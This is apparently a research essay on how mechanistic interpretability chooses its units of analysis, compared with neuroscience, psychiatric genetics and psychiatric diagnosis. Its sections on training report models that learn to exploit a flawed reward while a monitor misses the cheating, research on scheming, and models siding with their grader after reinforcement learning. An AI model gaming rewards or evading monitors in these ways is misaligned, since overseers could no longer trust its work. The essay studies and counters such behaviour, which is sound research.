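*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations and adopts the hypothesis that they are directions. Its April 2024 version adds that "there is no evidence of non-linear representations in neural networks". Engels and colleagues reported circular features a month later. One of the survey's arguments for linearity is that each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can use linear features at once, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode. That argument gives no reason to expect every feature to fit on one line, because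 a matrix can also rotate a plane. Nobody knows how many safety-relevant concepts need more than one dimension.

### Structures that span layers

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the output of every component, which stopped later layers from writing it back. Using a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer makes this kind of intervention harder to plan, because a property that persists through 32 layers can appear as 32 unrelated features.

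Barez and colleagues give a section to crosscoders, which look for features across layers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. It gives each feature one strength but a separate direction in every layer:

rebuilt activations at a layer = sum of (strength × the feature's direction at that layer)

For example, a feature with strength 2 might have the direction (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 20. It would contribute (2, 0) at layer 10 and (1.2, 1.6) at layer 20, and an engineer could subtract both as a single repair.

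If researchers could find regions like the "syntax region" Mueller and colleagues hope for, an engineer could disable all the components behind a dangerous skill at once, or further train only those components.

### Self-repair

In the indirect-object circuit, some attention heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled them, other heads that had contributed little did much of the copying instead. These backup heads changed what they did in response to the damage, unlike two heads that always do the same job.

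Some of the repair happens without any backup, because a transformer rescales its final activation vector to a standard length before producing its output. Suppose 6 units of this vector point towards the right answer, 3 of them from one head, and 8 units point in an unrelated, perpendicular direction. The vector's length is 10, so after rescaling to length 1, 0.6 points towards the answer. Without the head, the two parts are 3 and 8 and the length is about 8.5, so 0.35 points towards the answer after rescaling, instead of the 0.3 expected from halving 0.6.

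A list of units has no obvious heading for self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disabled head, because self-repair is a reaction to an intervention and not a part of the model. A researcher can still measure the head's own contribution by resetting it while holding all later components at their values from the normal run. To remove a dangerous ability, she also has to find and disable the components that compensate.

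### Decomposing the weights

Activations exist only while a model is processing an input, but the weights stay the same and hold everything the model has learned. Weight decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. In the two-neuron model, suppose a layer multiplies the activations by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). An engineer can write this matrix as a sum, with a semicolon between rows:

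[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first part acts only on flattery, which it multiplies by 4, and the second acts only on formality, which it multiplies by 2. If flattery is 2 and formality is 1, the layer outputs 8 and 2. If the engineer deletes the first part from the weights, the layer outputs 0 and 2. It will pass on no flattery for any other input either, so she doesn't have to steer the model each time it runs.

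A weight matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways, which makes it difficult to choose one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained the parts to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to work so that the model needs only a few of them for any single input. They tested the method on very small networks, and it requires so much computation that it is hard to apply to large ones.

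### Tracing behaviour to training data

Mueller and colleagues limit their survey to the computations between a model's input and its output. Training happens before any input arrives, so even a complete list of mediators would not include any training examples.

Training-data attribution estimates which examples made a behaviour more likely. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare, but nobody could afford to do this for billions of examples. TracIn, one of the cheaper methods that Barez and colleagues cover, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

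influence = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (slopes for the training example · slopes for the behaviour)

The slopes show how the model's error on each text changes as each weight changes, and the dot multiplies matching slopes and adds the results. In a model with two weights, one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1, a flattering reply with slopes (1, 3) and a training example with slopes (2, 1) give an influence of 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. A training step on that example lowered the error on the flattering reply by about 0.5, making the reply more likely. An example with slopes (3, −1) would have had no influence.

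An engineer can then delete, rewrite or give less weight to the most influential examples and train again. The persona vectors described earlier can also flag suspicious training data, so a study of directions may lead to the same repair. Engels and Nanda found that simple filters performed poorly, so neither method guarantees that the repair will work.

Filtering also requires someone to recognise the bad examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) studied models that learn to exploit a badly specified reward while a monitor misses some of the cheating. Dropping or penalising the samples the monitor flagged didn't stop the models from learning to cheat. Cloud's method, GRAFT, still trains on the flagged samples but lets them change only a set of extra parameters, which the developers later delete. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters,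 deleting the extra parameters reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended task.

GRAFT is the clearest case of an intervention that a list of a model's existing parts would not suggest. The engineer decides before training where in the model most of the cheating will go, instead of searching the finished model for the component behind it.

### Watching a model learn

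Learning dynamics is the study of how a model changes during training. Induction heads, for example, form suddenly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how researchers investigated this with "clamping", which holds chosen activations fixed while the model trains. Seeing what still develops shows researchers which parts have to form first. This kind of experiment isn't possible on a finished model, because all the parts are already there.

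A model may also pass through a stage in which it seems to have learned the task but hasn't. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) followed an agent learning the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, and in the others it could be anywhere. In the first phase, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In the second, it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase.

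A developer who tested the second-phase agent only with cheese in the corner might have thought it was ready. But the agent's errors fell in steps while an estimate of its complexity rose in steps. She could therefore test again when the estimate jumped and, if the agent failed, add more episodes with the cheese elsewhere.

### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The researchers checked it on several training setups, and hope that developers who know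 which pressure favours a misaligned trait can remove that pressure. The unit of analysis is a trait in a changing population of answers, not a component of a finished model.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = covariance between the trait and relative success + average change in the trait during transmission

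The second term is zero if each answer keeps its trait and only its probability changes. For example, a model might flatter the user in 50 of 100 replies and be trained with a reward that favours detail but does not depend on flattery. Of the flattering replies, 40 are detailed, compared with 20 of the others. If training multiplies the probability of each detailed reply by 1.2 and of each brief one by 0.7, the flattering share rises to 40 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7 = 55 in 100, because flattering replies were detailed more often than the others. If 30 replies of each kind had been detailed, the share would have stayed at 50.

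An engineer could therefore stop this rise in flattery without locating it in the model, by rewarding detail in a way that doesn't favour flattering replies. *Trait Hitchhiking* first tests the equation on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward was the same in every setting, and only the trait's relation to it varied. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with the reward and rarer when they correlated negatively.

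This result was expected, since the Price equation is true by definition. The equation becomes useful if researchers can measure its terms accurately in real models and if the correlations last long enough to allow predictions. The same study also covers small language models, with some traits measured in the output and others in the activations. An engineer could likewise track the average strength of a flattery direction throughout training, so research on directions and research on traits can support each other.

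Theories like these suggest other fixes. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes models more likely to reason about what will earn reward. If so, the mix of training tasks would be a safety decision. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines the traits a model has before reinforcement learning begins, because traits that are already common may become more so during training.

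The experimental evidence is thinner. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI reported that models sided more with their grader after further reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The models and their training differed, so the effect may be real but depend on details that nobody has identified.

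### What four surveys cover

A dash in the table means that the survey doesn't name the topic in its abstract, outline or criteria for including papers, although it may mention the topic elsewhere.

| Topic | Bereska and Gavves, 2024 | Mueller and colleagues, 2026 | Sawant and Krejčí, 2026 | Barez and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with several dimensions | Defines features as directions | Asks for more research | – | – |
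| Structures that span layers | – | Asks for more research | Cross-layer transcoders | Section |
| Self-repair | – | Mentioned as a problem with heads | – | – |
| Weight decomposition | – | – | – | – |
| Training-data attribution | – | – | – | Chapter |
| Learning dynamics | – | – | One study of induction heads | Chapter |
| Reinforcement learning | Recommended for future work | – | – | – |

Sawant and Krejčí show how a category can affect what a survey includes. Their criteria list circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and steering vectors. The clamping study meets these criteria because it concerns a circuit, but a study that traced the same behaviour to training examples, without looking inside the model, probably would not.

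The survey by Barez and colleagues, which is organised by research orientation rather than by unit, has the best coverage of training, with about ten pages each on learning dynamics and data attribution. Its organisation may not be the reason, since it is also far longer than most surveys and had room for more topics.

### Neglect and other explanations

A topic may be missing from a survey because it is too new. The studies of GRAFT, trait hitchhiking and Trait Selection Decomposition all date from October to December 2026, after Mueller and colleagues published.

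Another explanation is that researchers need checkpoints from different points in training to study learning, and few developers of leading models publish them. The replication on Olmo 3 was possible because its developers had released versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Some of these topics are also hard to describe in the field's current terms. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts by treating circuits as things that survive or disappear under training pressure, and concludes that the deeper problem is deciding what counts as a circuit. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that alignment research needs a vocabulary closer to the way training works. It proposes the cognitive pattern as a unit, meaning a computation that influences a model's actions and gains or loses influence through selection.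 If Betley is right, the current units do hold back research on training, but adding a chapter on training to a survey would not supply a better unit.

Reinforcement learning also has its own research community. *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of concrete open problems for mechanistic interpretability, asks what the training dynamics of such systems are like, but warns that it probably misses much relevant earlier work. Apollo Research came to the subject from testing models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that the organisation now prioritises studying how trends in training shape behaviour, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. The update doesn't mention how anyone had classified interpretability research.

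Mueller and colleagues used their own classification to point out that multidimensional features and regions were missing, so the charge of neglect is weakest for these two. They could identify these gaps because both belong in a list of mediators, whereas training data does not. An engineer who had read only their survey would therefore know to try a plane when a direction failed, but she would have to learn elsewhere that she could change the model's training data.

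## How other sciences replaced a unit of analysis

A field that starts with a poor unit of analysis can still replace it. Interpretability is too young to show how long that usually takes, but researchers in some older sciences have tried to replace theirs. Neuroscientists spent decades on single neurons, psychiatric geneticists on a few favourite genes, and psychiatrists on diagnoses defined by lists of symptoms. The neuroscientists and geneticists have largely switched to other units, but psychiatrists mostly still use theirs, although it has had prominent critics for years.

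### From single neurons to populations

The neuron doctrine began in the nineteenth century as the claim that the nervous system consists of separate cells. In 1972 Horace Barlow extended it to perception, proposing that a fairly small number of highly selective neurons could account for what an animal perceives. According to Hu and colleagues, neuroscientists first proposed "face cells", which respond mainly to faces, as an explanation of how the brain represents objects.

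Neuroscience's main tool, a fine electrode, suited the study of single neurons. A researcher lowered it until it picked up one cell, showed the animal pictures, and noted which ones made the cell fire. Few treatments depended on the single-neuron doctrine, because drugs, surgery and electrical stimulation all act on large numbers of neurons at once.

In a 1986 study of arm movements in monkeys, Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that analyzing neurons one at a time hid information that many neurons carry jointly. Each neuron fired for a wide range of directions, so no single neuron's activity identified the direction precisely. But the researchers could represent each neuron as a vector in its preferred direction, weighted by how strongly it fired, and add the vectors together. Suppose a neuron whose preferred direction is right fires 8 units above its usual rate, and one whose preferred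 direction is up fires 6 above. The sum is (8, 6), which points about 37 degrees above the horizontal. The researchers had still recorded their neurons one at a time, so the advance depended more on a new analysis than on a new instrument.

The doctrine was harder to apply to the prefrontal cortex, which helps animals plan and switch between tasks. Many cells there take part in several tasks and behave differently in each. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled cells in this region. If each cell had only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

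Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, tested how much information the population carried beyond the selectivity of its individual neurons. They altered the recorded activity so that no neuron, on average, responded more to one value of a task variable than to another. They could still decode the variable from the population. They kept the selective neurons and removed only their selectivity, though Hu and colleagues describe this as excluding those neurons.

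Two imaginary neurons show how this is possible. A monkey sees picture A or picture B and does either a recognition task or a recall task:

| Picture and task | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, recognition | 10 | 10 |
| A, recall | 0 | 0 |
| B, recognition | 0 | 10 |
| B, recall | 10 | 0 |

Each neuron averages 5 for A and 5 for B, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither carries any information about the picture. But comparing the two identifies the picture every time, because their responses match for A and differ for B.

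Other researchers began to study how a population's activity changes over time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Briefly silencing the planning area in one hemisphere pushed the population's activity off course, but it soon returned. When the researchers silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each hemisphere could apparently restore the other's activity, which a list of selective neurons would not have shown.

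Population coding had good evidence 14 years after Barlow's paper, but the experiment by Rigotti and colleagues came 41 years after it. By 2025, *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* presented mixed selectivity as an established property of the region.

### Where single neurons remained useful

Neuroscientists kept the single neuron as a unit of analysis. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports on monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Many prefrontal neurons responded to combinations of variables, but some responded only to a number and others only to the decision. Describing these selective neurons one at a time loses little information.

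The best unit also seems to vary between parts of the brain. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that neurons with mixed responses were more common in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex, even in the same memory task. An interpretability researcher might find that neurons are a good unit of analysis in one layer and a poor one in another.

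The causal evidence for face cells is strong but doesn't quite support Barlow's version of the doctrine. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which damaging, drugging or stimulating face-selective regions changed how animals or people perceived faces. Each procedure affects many neighbouring cells at once, so the experiments show that a group of selective cells matters, not that any single cell does.

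### Candidate genes for depression

In the 1990s geneticists could afford to test only a few genetic variants at a time, so they chose genes with a plausible role in the illness they were studying. For depression, the most popular choice was the serotonin transporter gene, particularly a variant called 5-HTTLPR, which makes part of the gene longer or shorter. A typical study compared a few hundred people with and without the variant. Researchers hoped such genes would provide biomarkers for depression.

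*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) describes two ways researchers responded when these studies gave conflicting results. Some proposed that a variant matters only in people who have suffered stress. A 2003 paper by Caspi and colleagues reporting such an effect for 5-HTTLPR had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Others suggested that different variants in the same genes were responsible. Both proposals explained the failures while keeping the same short list of genes.

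By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014). For 26 of these genes, they had combined the results of several studies, and seven of the 26 still appeared to be linked.

Small studies can produce many such links by chance. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links, of which 50 are real, and their studies are so small that they detect a real link only 10% of the time. They will find five real links and, with the usual 5% threshold, also report about 48 of the 950 false ones, so nine in ten of their positive findings will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the published studies were also small, and their findings often failed to replicate. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of how genes and environments interact, in which the median sample was 345 people. In that review, 96% of the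 new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate them.

Genome-wide association studies removed the need to guess which variants mattered by testing millions of them across the genome. They use a strict significance threshold, about 0.05 divided by a million, to allow for the number of tests. The strongest variant in a large study of depression multiplied the odds of the illness by only 1.044. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 34,100 people even if a researcher tested only that variant, or roughly 100 times the median sample in the review.

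Border and colleagues then tested the old hypotheses directly for the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression. They used data on 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. They used several measures of depression and also checked whether trauma or poverty changed a variant's effect, which meant about 640 tests for the 16 variants they examined individually. Chance alone should produce about two results below their significance threshold. They found one, for a variant that changed the severity of current symptoms by less than 2% per copy. One gene, DRD2, was linked to depression in one large dataset but not in the other. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

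Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues simulated a study that assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic experiences by coin toss. With a sample as large as theirs, they would still almost certainly have detected effects large enough for earlier studies to find. Their actual data also showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measures were good enough to detect a strong influence.

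The candidate-gene approach hid the fact that very many variants contribute to depression, each by a tiny amount. Genome-wide studies had indicated this for years. But interest in the candidate genes had not fallen when Border and colleagues wrote, more than 25 years after the earliest work they counted, and they recommended abandoning the approach. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) tested candidate genes again, found no association, and supported the move to genome-wide studies.

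### Genes that few people study

Finding genes by a better method does not ensure that anyone will study them. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) notes that most research concentrates on about 2,000 of the 19,000 human genes. About 27% of human genes had never been the main subject of a paper. Zimmer (2018) gives the example of PNMA6F, whose purpose nobody knew.

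Stoeger and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of papers on each gene without any information about the gene's medical importance. The model used 430 properties, such as the gene's length and the amount of its protein in cells. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, where 1 would be perfect. A model that used only 15 of the properties reached 0.61. Many of those 15 had made genes easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

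Researchers also kept studying the genes they had started with. The 16% of genes described by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The genes' importance explains part of this pattern. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show certain signs of biological or medical importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention. The gene with the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, had no follow-up study until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues wrote their paper. They estimate that studying every gene adequately would take at least five decades at the current rate.

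Researchers had already found many of the neglected genes with new instruments. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson et al., 2024) examined 148 studies that measured the activity of large numbers of genes. Together, the studies identified 18,295 genes whose activity changed, but their titles and abstracts named only 161. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, but the 161 were already much better studied than the rest. Researchers were leaving out unfamiliar genes when they wrote up their results.

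Researchers had little to gain in citations by highlighting well-studied genes. Across biomedical research, papers on less-studied genes have tended to attract more citations since 2001, although Richardson and colleagues found no clear advantage or penalty for large-scale studies. Among the yes-or-no factors they tested, the best predictor of whether authors would highlight a gene was whether a public catalogue offered a ready-made plasmid, a loop of DNA that carries the gene into cells. Software libraries may influence interpretability research in a similar way, and in both cases the direction of causation is unclear. Laboratories may choose genes because plasmids exist, or make plasmids for the genes they already study.

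An interpretability researcher with a dictionary of a million SAE features faces a similar temptation to write only about the ones with familiar labels, even if she searches them all.

### Diagnoses that came to seem real

Psychiatrists adopted strict diagnostic categories because their diagnoses were inconsistent. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) explains that in the 1970s schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain, because psychiatrists in the two countries diagnosed it differently. This affected treatment, since lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which gave explicit criteria for each disorder. The association tested whether different psychiatrists using the criteria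 would reach the same diagnosis.

Patients may have different illnesses even when clinicians agree on their diagnosis. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations, and two patients may have only one symptom in common. A trial of a drug for "depression" may therefore average over several conditions that respond differently.

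Hyman argues that people came to treat these categories as natural kinds, divisions that exist whether or not anyone names them. He had seen the consequences as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001. Grant review panels and journals almost always required researchers to use DSM criteria. Many genetic studies had money to collect only enough information for a DSM diagnosis, so later researchers had little data for regrouping the patients. Most scientists knew that the categories were provisional, he writes, but in practice the diagnoses "controlled the research questions they could ask, and perhaps, even imagine".

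His best example is the treatment of cognitive symptoms in schizophrenia. Problems with working memory and control of thought cause much of the lasting disability, and existing drugs barely help. The DSM criteria didn't mention these problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the criteria as the scientific consensus, and held that it could not on its own recognise cognitive symptoms as something a new drug could treat. Companies had made no significant effort to develop such drugs, even though useful scientific leads existed. The NIMH, the FDA, universities and industry had to hold a series of special meetings to find a way forward.

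This nearly passes Lewis's test for causation. If the DSM had listed cognitive symptoms, companies could have sought approval for drugs to treat them without waiting for those meetings, and some would probably have started sooner. Hyman is a critic of the system and took part in the events he describes, but he was also well placed to see why the work had stalled. The case is much stronger evidence that a classification can influence which interventions get pursued than anything in the record of interpretability surveys. The DSM had this influence because funders, journals and regulators enforced it, whereas researchers can publish a paper on neurons without using a survey's headings.

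### What the Research Domain Criteria have delivered

In 2010 the NIMH introduced an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). RDoC encourages researchers to study disruptions in normal functions, such as attention or learning from rewards (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*). Each function varies along a continuum from normal to abnormal and may cut across several diagnoses. Instead of comparing depressed patients with healthy people, for example, a researcher could measure how strongly everyone at a clinic responds to rewards, then look for a treatment that helps those who respond weakly.

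The NIMH used its budget to promote the new unit. *RDoC Funding Opportunities*, the institute's list of calls for proposals, includes two early calls for "dimensional approaches" to classifying patients and later ones for computational methods. These calls gave researchers a reason to work outside the DSM. NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders* says that researchers worldwide have taken up RDoC's principles. NIMH is assessing its own program here, but the framework has clearly produced funding and a shared vocabulary.

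RDoC has not yet changed treatment much. No approved treatment has come from a programme designed explicitly on RDoC principles. Drug developers still work in a system built around diagnoses, and they have no formal guidelines for running trials based on RDoC functions instead. RDoC remains a research framework and has not replaced the DSM in the clinic.

RDoC's own categories may also need revision. A committee can choose functions that are better units than the DSM's disorders and still draw the boundaries between them in the wrong places. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health gave about $650,000 to a Stanford project, *Examining the hierarchical structure of the RDoC framework*, whose summary argues that researchers need to validate and refine the framework using large datasets. *RDoC more than a decade later* argues that the early claims of Thomas Insel, then the NIMH's director,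 shaped public understanding of RDoC to its detriment, and asks whether the programme has since become more modest.

RDoC came thirty years after the DSM's explicit criteria, and the diagnoses have survived for sixteen years since. They have lasted partly because they give doctors, insurers and courts the common language they need. Hyman himself doesn't want to abolish it.

### What made each field change

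| Possible cause | Neuroscience | Genetics of depression | Psychiatric diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruments | Helpful, but early population studies pooled cells recorded singly | Essential, because geneticists needed cheap genome-wide tests | Still no objective tests for most disorders |
| Larger data | Many neurons analysed together | Hundreds of thousands of people | Family and genetic data that don't match the DSM's boundaries |
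| Funders' rules | No clear role | An NIMH advisory group also recommended moving on | First protected the DSM, then promoted RDoC |
| Failed treatments | No clear role | No clear role | Drugs that barely helped cognitive symptoms exposed a gap |

Researchers rarely abandoned a unit of analysis just because it failed. Candidate-gene results failed to replicate for years, and researchers responded by revising the hypothesis to include stress. Neuroscientists and geneticists moved away from the old unit when a new one produced results the old one couldn't, such as decoding a movement from many broadly tuned cells or finding variants that hold up in large samples. Psychiatry has plenty of evidence against its categories but no alternative that doctors can use to choose better treatments.

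Interpretability followed the same pattern. Many researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis only once sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produced readable features, and Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority only after ordinary probes had outperformed them.

Funders changed what psychiatrists studied more easily than they changed what psychiatrists could show. A funding rule can change which data researchers collect within a few years, but it doesn't determine whether the new categories predict who will respond to a drug. Similarly, a funder that wanted interpretability researchers to study subspaces instead of directions could probably get many papers on subspaces without getting better repairs.

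### Why neural networks may be easier to correct

Artificial networks allow experiments that brains don't. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, whereas birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other regions downstream, which makes the silenced region look more essential than it is. A researcher can't restore a damaged bird and try again. With three identical copies of a language model, she can disable an attention head in one, hold the later components fixed in a second, and retrain the third to see whether the ability returns.

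She can also record every neuron on every input, while a neuroscientist usually samples a tiny fraction. If a unit fails, she can go back to the same inputs and try another. But complete access doesn't by itself reveal the right unit. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour.

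Geneticists needed data from hundreds of thousands of people to reject their candidate genes. An interpretability researcher can run a small model on that many prompts in a day, but 100,000 runs of one model are more like 100,000 measurements of one person than measurements of 100,000 people. To learn whether a unit of analysis works for models in general, she needs many separately trained models, and only a few organisations can afford to train even one of the largest.

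Researchers can also build networks in which they know the answer, much as Chanin and colleagues did with their artificial features. Psychiatrists can't check a diagnostic system this way because they have no patients whose disorders they designed. However, a method that succeeds on an artificial network may still fail on a real one.

Interpretability moved quickly from neurons to SAE features and then to serious doubts about those features between 2020 and 2025. Neuroscience took about four decades to cover similar ground. Having neuroscience as a guide may explain some of the speed, although Hu and colleagues observe that research on vision networks still went through the same early stage of looking for meaningful single units. Models also change much faster than brains do, so researchers may drop a unit because they have moved on to a new model, not because anyone has tested the unit properly.

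Faster experiments do less to reduce the human causes of delay. The neglected genes, for example, were already in the researchers' own results. The three cases also come from fields in which somebody noticed the problem. A poor unit that nobody has questioned leaves no history of correction, so these cases probably make correction look more likely than it is.

The FDA's reliance on the DSM helped keep the DSM's categories in place. Interpretability has had no equivalent so far, but it could get one if a regulator began to accept one kind of evidence as proof that a model is safe, such as a list of SAE features with none labelled "deception". Companies would then have a reason to produce such lists and little reason to look for deception using any other unit, even after researchers had found a better one.
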